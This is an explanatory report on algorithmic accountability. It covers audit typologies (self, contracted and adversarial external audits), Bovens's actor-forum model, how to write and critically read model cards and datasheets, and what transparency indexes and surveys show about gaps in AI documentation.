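# Model cards, datasheets and first-, second- and third-party algorithmic audits: who is accountable to whom

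## The parties to an audit and how to tell who answers to whom

Algorithmic accountability means making the people who build and run automated systems answer for what those systems do. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, face recognition and general-purpose language models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists cases where such systems wrongly denied people of colour welfare benefits, mortgages and kidney transplants, and where biased face recognition contributed to wrongful arrests. The people affected usually cannot inspect the system.

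Outsiders learn about an algorithmic system mostly from documents and audits. The documents usually come from the developer. A model card is a short, structured summary of a trained model, and a datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset. An audit is a check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The organisation being examined is the auditee. People use the word "audit" for checks by the auditee's own staff, by a firm it hires, or by a newspaper investigating against its wishes.

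### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense is much narrower than the one in political talk, where "accountability" can mean almost any virtue of a well-run institution. Bovens likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". A Dutch scholar of public administration, he had the institutions of the European Union in mind, where the actor might be a commissioner and the forum a parliament. For an algorithmic system, the actor is the company that develops or deploys it, and the forum may be the company's board, a customer, a regulator, a court or the public.

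Under this definition, a company that addresses its explanation to nobody in particular is not accountable, because it has no forum. A company that is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, has no obligation, although Bovens allows that an obligation can be informal or even self-imposed and gives voluntary audits as an example. The definition also excludes accounts that nobody can question.

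Scholars had disagreed about whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens thought the possibility of sanctions does belong, because it distinguishes answering for one's conduct from handing over information. A forum that hears an explanation, finds it satisfactory and imposes no sanction has still done its job. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get a wrong put right, and bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty.

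The forum that judges may also be different from the one that punishes. A national audit office can expose waste but usually cannot stop it, so parliament reads the report and presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens calls this two-step arrangement "diagonal" accountability. It fits auditors of algorithms well, because they also seldom have power of their own, and the value of their findings depends on who backs them.

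Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and publishes the shares of older and younger applicants that the software recommends. The figures are accurate and show an unflattering gap. A rejected 58-year-old applicant reads them and asks the company for an explanation, but it has no duty to reply and does not. The company has been transparent, but it is not accountable to the applicant. If the same figures also went to a city agency that could summon the company, ask why the gap existed and suspend sales if the answer was poor, the company would be accountable to that agency.

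If a newspaper reports on the table and customers start to leave, the case is harder to classify. Bovens counts journalists as possible forums and a ruined reputation as a possible consequence, so this could count as accountability if the company feels bound to respond. But Bovens is cautious about accountability to society at large, because interest groups and the public often have no means of passing judgment and imposing sanctions.

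Bovens also described a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to find who should answer for a decision that passed through many people. With hiring software, for example, the vendor trained the model and the employer chose how to use it, so each can blame the other. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 86 per cent of respondents thought that vendor and client should both bear responsibility for bias in bought-in tools or data.

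### Documentation, evaluation, audit and assurance

Documentation is the written record that a system's makers keep or publish about its purpose, data and tests. Its contents are the makers' own claims until someone checks them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" as a broader term, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. It reserves "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as a stated amount of computing power used in training. The paper is a proposal from a large group of researchers, several of whom work at organisations that test AI models.

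*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of how a product behaves with clearly stated expectations. Running a face recognition system on ten thousand photographs and recording the error rate for each skin tone is an evaluation. It becomes an audit when somebody compares those rates with a stated limit, for example that no group's rate may be more than twice another's, and reports whether the system meets it. The auditor also needs something to examine. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the system's capacity to be independently checked, which depends on such things as logs and traceable data. A company can publish a lot of information about a system and still keep no logs that an auditor could test.

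Assurance is the confidence that a reader can reasonably place in an audit's conclusion, given its scope, access and methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level one and judged that levels three and four were not yet feasible, so a bare statement that a frontier system has "passed an audit" should provide little reassurance.

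Researchers disagree about whether work done without the company's cooperation counts as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term, for its own purposes, for checks in which the auditor has formal access and reaches an outcome such as pass or fail. Raji and colleagues also observe that, by convention, scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profit groups is not considered auditing. Yet they credit such scrutiny with moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the redesign of products already in use. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use the term more broadly to include this outside work. Their usage is better for asking who has held whom to account, because a narrower definition would exclude some of the most effective checks on record.

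### Who does the auditing

Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Internal teams carry out first-party audits. In 2018, the press reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Contractors carry out second-party audits, as the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. Independent people or organisations with no contractual relationship to the audited organisation carry out third-party audits. For example, the news organisation ProPublica had no contract with Northpointe when it showed that the firm's scores for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

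From here on, first-party audits are called self-audits, second-party audits are called contracted audits, and third-party audits are called adversarial external audits. "Adversarial" means that the auditor needs neither a contract nor the company's consent, and doesn't imply that the auditor is hostile.

To find out how such audits work in practice, Costanza-Chock and colleagues compiled a list of 438 individuals and 189 organisations. The list also includes advocates, academics, regulators and others whose work only relates to audits, so these numbers don't measure the size of the auditing profession, although people sometimes cite them as if they did. The researchers interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system.

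Those auditors mostly used their own methods, and only 7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools. About three quarters checked accuracy, fairness and the quality of the training data, which can be measured numerically, while about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision.

Support for disclosure was much more common than disclosure itself. Among all respondents, 82 per cent favoured mandatory publication of audit results, at least in part. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation of any kind and four supplied results. Several said that agreements with clients forbade it. These counts probably understate how much auditors had published, since some people skip requests for links, but the error would have to be large to change this finding. Respondents who named the best auditors in the field tended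 to name those who publish.

No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 58 per cent of second-party and 50 per cent of third-party auditors. The groups were very small, with 12, 16 and 11 people in the three roles, and some people had more than one role.

The survey's results on consequences matter most for Bovens's model. Twenty-eight of 43 auditors (65 per cent) said they lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80 per cent had recommended changes that nobody carried out. Three quarters of respondents also described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present, which left few other forums to take up a neglected finding. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told the researchers that the only leverage at the time was the risk to a company's reputation, and only sometimes. The survey predates several of the laws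 that now require audits, and most of its respondents were in the United States, so it is useful as a baseline but a poor guide to the field's present state.

### Two meanings of "third-party"

Auditors of factories and offices were using the same three labels in a different sense. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes guidance for auditing management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue aims such as quality. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the latest edition of ISO 19011, defines a first-party audit as one conducted "by, or on behalf of" the organisation itself. A second-party audit is conducted by a party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party audit is conducted by an independent auditing body, such as one that issues certificates, or by a government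 agency or regulator.

ISO classifies auditors by whose interest they serve, while the 2022 typology by Costanza-Chock and colleagues classifies them by whether they have a contract with the auditee. A company that wants a certificate normally pays the certifier, so the certifier is a third party under ISO's definition and a second party under the typology. A consultant who runs an internal audit on the company's behalf is a first party under ISO's definition.

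| Who does the checking | ISO | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Name used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | Self-audit |
| A consultant working on the developer's behalf | First party | Second party | Contracted audit |
| A customer checking its supplier | Second party | Not named | Customer's audit |
| A certifier that the developer pays | Third party | Second party | Contracted audit |
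| A journalist or academic with no contract | Not named | Third party | Adversarial external audit |

AI researchers do not agree on the terms either. Raji co-wrote *Who Audits the Auditors?* and, in the same year with other colleagues, *Outsider Oversight*, which describes a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Its example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit engaged by Facebook in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. By the contract test, that was a second-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit rules, applies the contract test and counts the big accountancy firms as second parties. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, use "third-party" for auditors whom the developer may well be paying.

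The names in the last column of the table follow the contract because it shows to whom an auditor has obligations, which is the first thing a reader needs to know to tell who answers to whom. ISO's usage has the advantage of separating a consultant who works for the client from a certifier that must answer for its impartiality, whereas the 2022 typology groups them together.

The choice matters in practice when a law or an advertisement uses the term "third-party". pymetrics, another seller of candidate-screening software, promoted a study of its product as a third-party audit, although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Members of the research community protested in an open letter. Statutes can be misread in the same way. For instance, a law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 will require large AI developers to retain an "independent third party" (Levi,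 Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which makes the audit a contracted one. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Even Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York City's law on hiring tools as requiring third-party audits, although their own definition would make the auditor a second party, because the employer or vendor normally hires it.

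One arrangement fits neither scheme. An outside body may examine a developer's system without taking a fee, using access that the developer grants and can withdraw. This report calls that consent-based review. Such a reviewer is hardly a contractor in the ordinary sense, but it has often signed an agreement about access, so it cannot claim to have no contractual relationship. Under ISO's scheme it is neither a customer nor a certifier, and a government institute that tests models by invitation resembles a regulator but lacks a regulator's powers. Even without a fee, the reviewer can depend heavily on the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information typically comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

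### Six questions to ask of any audit

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit regimes in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and concluded that an audit's label reveals less than it appears to. They compared how each regime chooses its targets and scope, protects the auditor's independence, grants access and legal protection, sets professional standards and requires action afterwards. Those features, together with Bovens's concepts of actor and forum, suggest six questions to ask about an audit.

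1. *Who pays?* An auditor who lives on the auditee's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would weaken the dependence.
2. *Who chooses the auditor and the scope?* An honest audit can be too narrow to matter. Raji and colleagues cite criticism of Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating on fairness while harder matters, such as privacy and whether the product works at all, received less attention.
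3. *Who grants access?* Some auditors can only send a model questions and read the answers, while others can inspect its internal workings and the company's records. Whoever grants access can often also take it away.
4. *Who controls publication?* O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not demand disclosure, because clients "simply won't hire me".
5. *To whom does the auditor answer?* ISO distinguishes the audit client, who requests the audit, from the auditee, who undergoes it. They may be one and the same company, in which case the auditor reports to the organisation under examination.
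6. *Who can impose a consequence?* This is seldom the auditor. It may be a regulator, a court or a customer prepared to leave, and a report that never reaches any of them changes only what the auditee itself chooses to change.

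## Writing a model card and a datasheet

Researchers proposed model cards and datasheets in 2018, when there was no standard way to describe a trained model or dataset on release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) provided a longer list of questions for dataset creators. It went through about two years of revision, and the final version appeared in 2021.

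Both proposals responded to failures that were discovered late. Mitchell and colleagues observed that systematic errors in commercial face analysis and other products became known only after launch, when the people affected spoke up. A company choosing a model could not find out beforehand which people it would fail for. Gebru and colleagues traced part of the problem to data, since models tend to perform badly in conditions that differ from those in their training data.

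The word "datasheet" comes from electronics, where every component has one, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues used the capacitor to explain why components need datasheets. All capacitors roughly follow one idealised mathematical model, but each departs from it in small ways that may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another, so an engineer needs the measurements. The comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks, because international standards specify which tests component makers should run, so an engineer can compare two makers' figures. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that machine learning had no standard tests and no standard format for results.

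### The nine parts of a model card

Suppose a company sells banks a model that checks whether a customer's photograph and the picture on an identity document show the same person. The headings below come from Mitchell and colleagues, and the entries are invented.

| Part | A useful entry | An evasive entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, type of model, changes since the last version, an address for questions | "A state-of-the-art AI model" |
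| Intended use | "For adults opening a bank account, with staff reviewing every rejection. Not for searching crowds." | "Suits a wide range of identity needs" |
| Factors | "Skin type, age, camera and lighting probably matter. We tested skin type and age; our images have no camera data." | "Performance may vary" |
| Metrics | Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, the threshold, and the reason for choosing it | "94% accurate" |
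| Evaluation data | A named public test set, why the developer chose it, and which images it dropped | "An internal benchmark" |
| Training data | "Proprietary, collected 2019–2024; 80% group A, 20% group B" | "Large and diverse data" |
| Quantitative analyses | Errors and number of images for each group and combination of groups | One overall score |
| Ethical considerations | "A wrongful rejection can leave someone without an account, so banks should offer a check in person." | "We take fairness seriously" |
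| Caveats and recommendations | "We tested few people over 70. Run a trial on your own customers first." | "Results may differ in practice" |

The factors entry is the best protection against a card that makes a model look better than it is, because an author who fills it in honestly has to disclose what wasn't tested. Mitchell and colleagues ask the author to list everything likely to affect performance, list which of these factors the tests covered, and explain any difference. In their sample card for a model that detects smiles, they list race and skin type as likely to matter, but say they tested only gender and age because the public dataset they used had no labels for the rest.

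Other parts give developers more discretion. They may define the intended use as broadly or narrowly as they like, and they need not reveal proprietary training methods. Where the training data is secret, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic facts, such as how the data is distributed across groups. Their second sample card, for a Google-affiliated model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is, lists the training data as proprietary but still gives two useful details, the kinds of website it came from and the definition of "toxic" that the labellers used.

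Some current entries give less detail. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the architecture of Gemini Robotics ER 2 by saying that it is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and referring readers to that model's card. This avoids repetition, but makes the entry's quality depend on the other card.

### A worked example of error rates

The supplier of the identity checker tests it on 1,000 images, 800 of people in group A and 200 of people in group B. The last row of the table covers women over 60 in group B.

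| | Images | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 5–8% |
| Group A | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2–4% |
| Group B | 200 | 36 | 18% | 13–24% |
| Women over 60 in group B | 20 | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |

The overall error rate of 6 per cent is correct, but it matches neither group's rate. Group B's error rate is six times group A's. The overall rate also depends on each group's share of the test set. A bank whose customers are half group A and half group B should expect errors in 10.5 per cent of cases. If group A had made up 95 per cent of the supplier's test set, the same model would have had an overall error rate of 3.75 per cent.

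The last column shows how much each result could vary by chance. The intervals use Wilson's method, a common choice for small samples. If the supplier repeated the test many times with fresh images, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true error rate. For the 20 women over 60, the interval runs from 11 to 47 per cent. The supplier can fairly conclude that the model's error rate is higher for these women than for group A, but not that it is higher than for group B as a whole, because group B's rate of 18 per cent lies well inside the interval.

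Readers cannot tell any of this from "25 per cent" alone. One error in four images also gives 25 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 70 per cent. The author must therefore give the number of images behind every rate. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals where possible, but their template has no separate prompt for the size of each group, so an author can easily leave it out.

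### Choices left to the author

Even an honest author has to decide which errors to report. Suppose a model checks whether each image shows the true owner of a document or an impostor. In group A it wrongly rejects 12 of 400 owners and wrongly accepts 12 of 400 impostors. In group B it wrongly rejects 30 of 100 owners and wrongly accepts 6 of 100 impostors. A supplier that published only wrongful acceptances would report rates of 3 per cent for group A and 6 per cent for group B. It would leave out the wrongful rejection rates, 3 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, which are the ones honest customers care about.

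The threshold matters as much. The model produces a similarity score, and someone at the supplier or the bank decides how high it must be to count as a match. If they lower the threshold, wrongful rejections in group B might fall from 30 to 10 while wrongful acceptances rise from 6 to 26. The total is still 36 errors, but more of them now harm victims of fraud instead of honest customers. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where operators fear missed matches while the people being watched fear false ones. They recommend publishing every type of error, stating which type the developer prioritized and why, and letting readers of a digital card adjust the threshold.

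Choosing which groups to report is harder. Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of groups as well as for single ones. They cite a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, and found no discrimination against Black women. But the secretaries were white women and the Black factory workers were men. The smile detector also made a mistake that separate figures for men and for older people could have obscured: it wrongly detected smiles most often on the faces of older men. However, dividing the images into more groups leaves fewer in each, which widens the confidence intervals, and the card's author also has to find labels for race or gender. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves and want any others marked as perceived.

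A model card also lists the uses to rule out. The sample card for the smile detector excludes inferring emotion, because the labellers had judged only what faces looked like, and the card for the toxicity model excludes fully automated moderation. Such warnings help a careful buyer, but they can also serve the developer, who may point to the list when a customer ignores it and somebody is harmed. A long list of excluded uses is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the developer also does something to prevent those uses.

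### The seven groups of questions in a datasheet

Gebru and colleagues arranged the datasheet questions by the stages of a dataset's life. They want a dataset's makers to read most of the questions before collecting any data, while the plan can still change. They oppose filling in datasheets automatically because the makers benefit mainly from having to think about the answers.

1. *Motivation.* Why did the makers create the dataset, and who paid? "To advance research" would fit any dataset. A useful answer names the task and the funder.
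2. *Composition.* What does each item consist of, how many are there, what is missing, and can a user identify people or learn sensitive facts about them? "A diverse sample" is evasive where the makers could have given numbers for each group.
3. *Collection process.* Where did the data come from, who did the work and for what pay, and did the people in it know and agree? "Publicly available sources" leaves nearly all of this out.
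4. *Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling.* What did the makers change or discard, and did they keep the originals? "We removed low-quality images" is of little help without the rule and the number removed.
5. *Uses.* What have people done with the data, and what should nobody do with it? A useful answer gives the reason as well as the warning.
6. *Distribution.* Who may have the data, under what licence, and does anyone else hold rights in it? "Free for research" is evasive if the makers don't own the photographs.
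7. *Maintenance.* Who hosts the dataset, corrects it and deletes items from it? "Updated as needed" commits nobody, whereas a named contact and a list of known errors give users something to act on.

A dataset's makers can skip questions that don't apply and write "unknown" where they have no answer. Gebru and colleagues prefer a partial datasheet to none.

The 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" includes a worked datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs that researchers released in 2007 for testing face recognition. Gebru and colleagues, who hadn't made the dataset, worked from public sources. Their answers on provenance are good. Software collected the pictures from news sites, and an operator took each person's name from the caption, so a wrong caption could produce a wrong label. The program that located faces missed most side views, so the set contains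 few of them. About 84 per cent of the people are white and 78 per cent are male.

The answers on consent are much weaker. Gebru and colleagues answered "Unknown" when asked whether the people in the photographs had been notified, but two questions later they wrote that nobody had explicitly informed those people. Asked about sensitive data, with race and biometric data given as examples, they answered that the dataset contains nothing confidential, but data can be sensitive without being confidential. On possible harm they wrote, "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." Someone who appeared once in a local newspaper might not agree that the risk is minimal. They also noted that newspapers owned the copyright and that there was no licence, then said in the next answer that no restrictions applied.

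A more useful entry would have been just as short: "We took these photographs from news sites. Nobody asked the people in them or told them, and they have no way to withdraw. The newspapers own the copyright and have not licensed it. A company could use the set to train software that identifies people without their knowledge." If the people who proposed datasheets could make this mistake on a dataset they had chosen for its exemplary documentation, a product team with a deadline will probably do worse. The final version of the paper drops this example and keeps another on film reviews.

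An early version of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, but product teams tended to avoid it, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions into the other sections. After comments from lawyers, they also replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones relevant to it, such as whether people could withdraw their consent. A dataset's makers can answer these without judging their own compliance, which somebody else then has to assess.

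### Who reads these documents and what the readers can do

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for seven kinds of reader. A bank buying the identity checker would look at its intended uses and its error rates for people like the bank's customers. A programmer building it into an app would need the thresholds and the known failures. The seven also include policymakers, rival developers and the people a model affects, who might use a card to "pursue remedies". Datasheets are primarily for the makers and users of datasets, but Gebru and colleagues hoped that journalists, consumer advocates and the people in the data would benefit too.

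Neither proposal gives these readers the powers of a forum in Bovens's sense. The closest a model card comes is an address for questions, while a datasheet names a contact and lists corrections. Neither proposal requires the developer to reply, although legislators have since made some documentation compulsory. A bank can refuse to buy the software, but it could do that before model cards existed. The customer whom the software wrongly rejects is in the worst position, because she may not know that the bank used a model, let alone which version.

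Both groups of researchers hoped that concern for reputation would encourage documentation. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish cards because cards help users choose between models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) offers some support for this. It analysed 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. Popularity with programmers may reward developers for publishing cards, but it does little to make the cards accurate.

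Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether intentional or not. They recommended combining cards with third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better ways for users to report problems. Gebru and colleagues also acknowledged the limit in their 2020 draft, stating that a datasheet is not meant as verification or proof of what a dataset contains. They warned in the same draft that the answers could expose a dataset's owner to legal risk, which gives the owner a reason to be vague. The final version omits both remarks but concedes that organisations would have to change their incentives.

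### From model cards to system cards

A model card describes one model, but most products contain several, along with ordinary software and human staff, as engineers at Meta pointed out in February 2022. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that might help to remove harmful posts in one system and to recommend entertaining ones in another, with quite different effects on users. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed the system card, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data. The first system card explained to ordinary users how Instagram ranks the posts in their feeds.

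AI laboratories adopted the name for a different kind of document, a long technical report that accompanies a major release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on a model that makes pictures from written requests, acknowledges both model cards and system cards as inspirations. In an early trial, the model's pictures of people were mostly of young white women. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT, the separate program that passes requests to DALL·E 3, rewrite vague requests to specify more varied people. A card on DALL·E 3 alone would have missed this remedy. OpenAI also disclosed that the version it launched had scored 64.0 on an internal test of this rewriting, although another had scored 77.1, and gave speed and ease of use among its reasons for the choice. This entry is useful by the standard of the table above because it lets a reader disagree with the decision.

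Language models shifted the emphasis towards misuse and danger. The system card that OpenAI appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers convincing falsehoods, illicit advice and the work of outside experts, and concedes that the safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". Mitchell and colleagues had included risks and safeguards under ethical considerations, but they were thinking mainly of single-purpose models that fail some groups more than others. A current card deals with how people could misuse a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules, because with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model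 released in two forms with different safeguards, a difference that a description of the model alone would not capture.

These documents are now much longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review whose author admits to skipping parts. A specialist can learn far more from such a card than from a short one, but a buyer or an affected person may learn less. Whether a document is called a model card or a system card doesn't indicate its length or content. Google DeepMind still uses the older term, "model card", for what its *Model cards* page describes as simple, structured overviews, and Brundage and colleagues point out that documents under either name often cover both the model and the system around it.

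Developers also revise cards after release. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected the model name in some figures and credited an outside organisation for its part in one evaluation. OpenAI made a more important change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release, adding a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Both companies listed these changes in dated logs, so a reader who had relied on the first version could see what had changed.

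## Checking published documentation and holding its author to it

A model card's usefulness depends on the decision it has to support. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Readers can ask the same questions of a card. For example, an official worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a model can do when somebody bypasses its safeguards, while error rates matter more to a bank choosing identity-checking software.

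### Five checks for a reader

Suppose the identity checker's supplier states in its model card that version 3.2 wrongly rejects fewer than 4 per cent of genuine customers. The bank can test this claim in five ways, starting with the cheapest.

1. *Look for missing parts.* The buyer goes through the nine parts of a model card and marks each one as answered, evaded or absent. For this bank, a missing breakdown by group matters more than a missing carbon figure.
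2. *Trace the claim to a test.* The buyer finds the test set, the threshold and the number of images. If the supplier tested 300 genuine customers and rejected nine, the rate is 3 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. The test doesn't establish the claim.
3. *Compare versions.* If the supplier tested version 3.1 and changed the threshold before release, the figure describes a product that the bank can't buy.
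4. *Look for outside confirmation.* A named tester who publishes its own report is better evidence than "independent experts reviewed our model". The bank can also run a trial on its own customers.
5. *Find out who could punish a false statement.* No AI-specific law may apply, in which case the bank can have the error rate written into its contract.

### What cards usually leave out

*What's documented in AI?* has the largest count of sections missing from model cards, although its data date from 2022. Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models on 1 October 2022. About 43 per cent of them (32,111) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

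| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked. More than half of the most popular models had no evaluation section. Only about 27 per cent of the evaluation sections that existed discussed results, usually as averages over a whole test set.

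A keyword search can't distinguish a useful entry from an evasive one, and it can miss a test reported under an unusual heading. The developer may not have written a filled section, since model-building software automatically inserted the text in about 85 per cent of the environmental sections.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a much smaller check of 100 Hugging Face cards, found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent of them but out-of-scope uses in only about 60 per cent. The earlier figure for evaluation was 15 per cent, but the two projects used different samples and different definitions of a completed part, so the difference doesn't show that cards improved.

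*What's documented in AI?* also reports an experiment on whether cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models as a control group. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the control group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. Only the second batch, of 16 models, gave evidence that cards attract users. Its downloads rose by 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10.6 to 47.5 per cent, while the control group showed no significant change.

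Each of those cards was almost 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. Someone who had not built the model could therefore make its documentation look thorough in less than an hour, presumably without running new tests.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of the largest developers' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from the sources of training data to whether the company publishes a whistleblower protection policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third and latest edition.

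| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The method changed each time, which may explain some of the apparent rise and later collapse in the averages. In 2024 the researchers kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports, in which each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) treats the improvement as a sign that the Index, along with other pressures, makes companies more open. That is plausible, but some of the new points came from companies stating things nobody had asked them about before, such as that they used no human labour to create training data.

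In 2025 the researchers replaced most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list those it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Midjourney and xAI shared the lowest score, 14.

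Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the harder questions. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost two to six. The clearest evidence of real decline is a company no longer disclosing something it used to. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the highest.

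A score also partly reflects a company's effort, because companies could respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the average by almost ten points. A high score does not mean that a company's statements are true or that its model is safe, because the Index gives credit for disclosing bad results as well as good ones.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The 2025 edition is more useful to someone reading a model card for its list of weak spots. Most companies published a wide range of evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the company releases the code and the prompts (the exact inputs it gave the model).

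No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on a test's questions and answers may be recalling them, so a high score on a long-published test deserves less weight than the same score on questions written after training ended.

Claims of perfect safety need care. If a developer makes 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, about ten thousand of a million such requests would succeed. A common rule of thumb when no attempt succeeds is to divide three by the number of attempts to get the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for the success rate. The rule assumes that the attempts were independent and resembled those that real users make, which is doubtful if determined attackers keep changing their methods.

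Outside testing helps only if the reader can find out what the testers did. Only some companies let outsiders evaluate a model before release. A useful entry names the testers, the version they used, the time they had and the access they received. It also states who paid them and whether they could publish without approval.

Even specialists find it difficult to match the tested version of a model to the released one. Developers may change a model after testing it, release it with different safeguards or serve customers a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The Index has indicators for change logs and for quantisation because the published results may not match the product in use after an update or quantisation. A reader can start by comparing the model's exact name and date in the results with those in the product, then ask the developer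 about any difference.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Sometimes a model has no card to check when the public starts using it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

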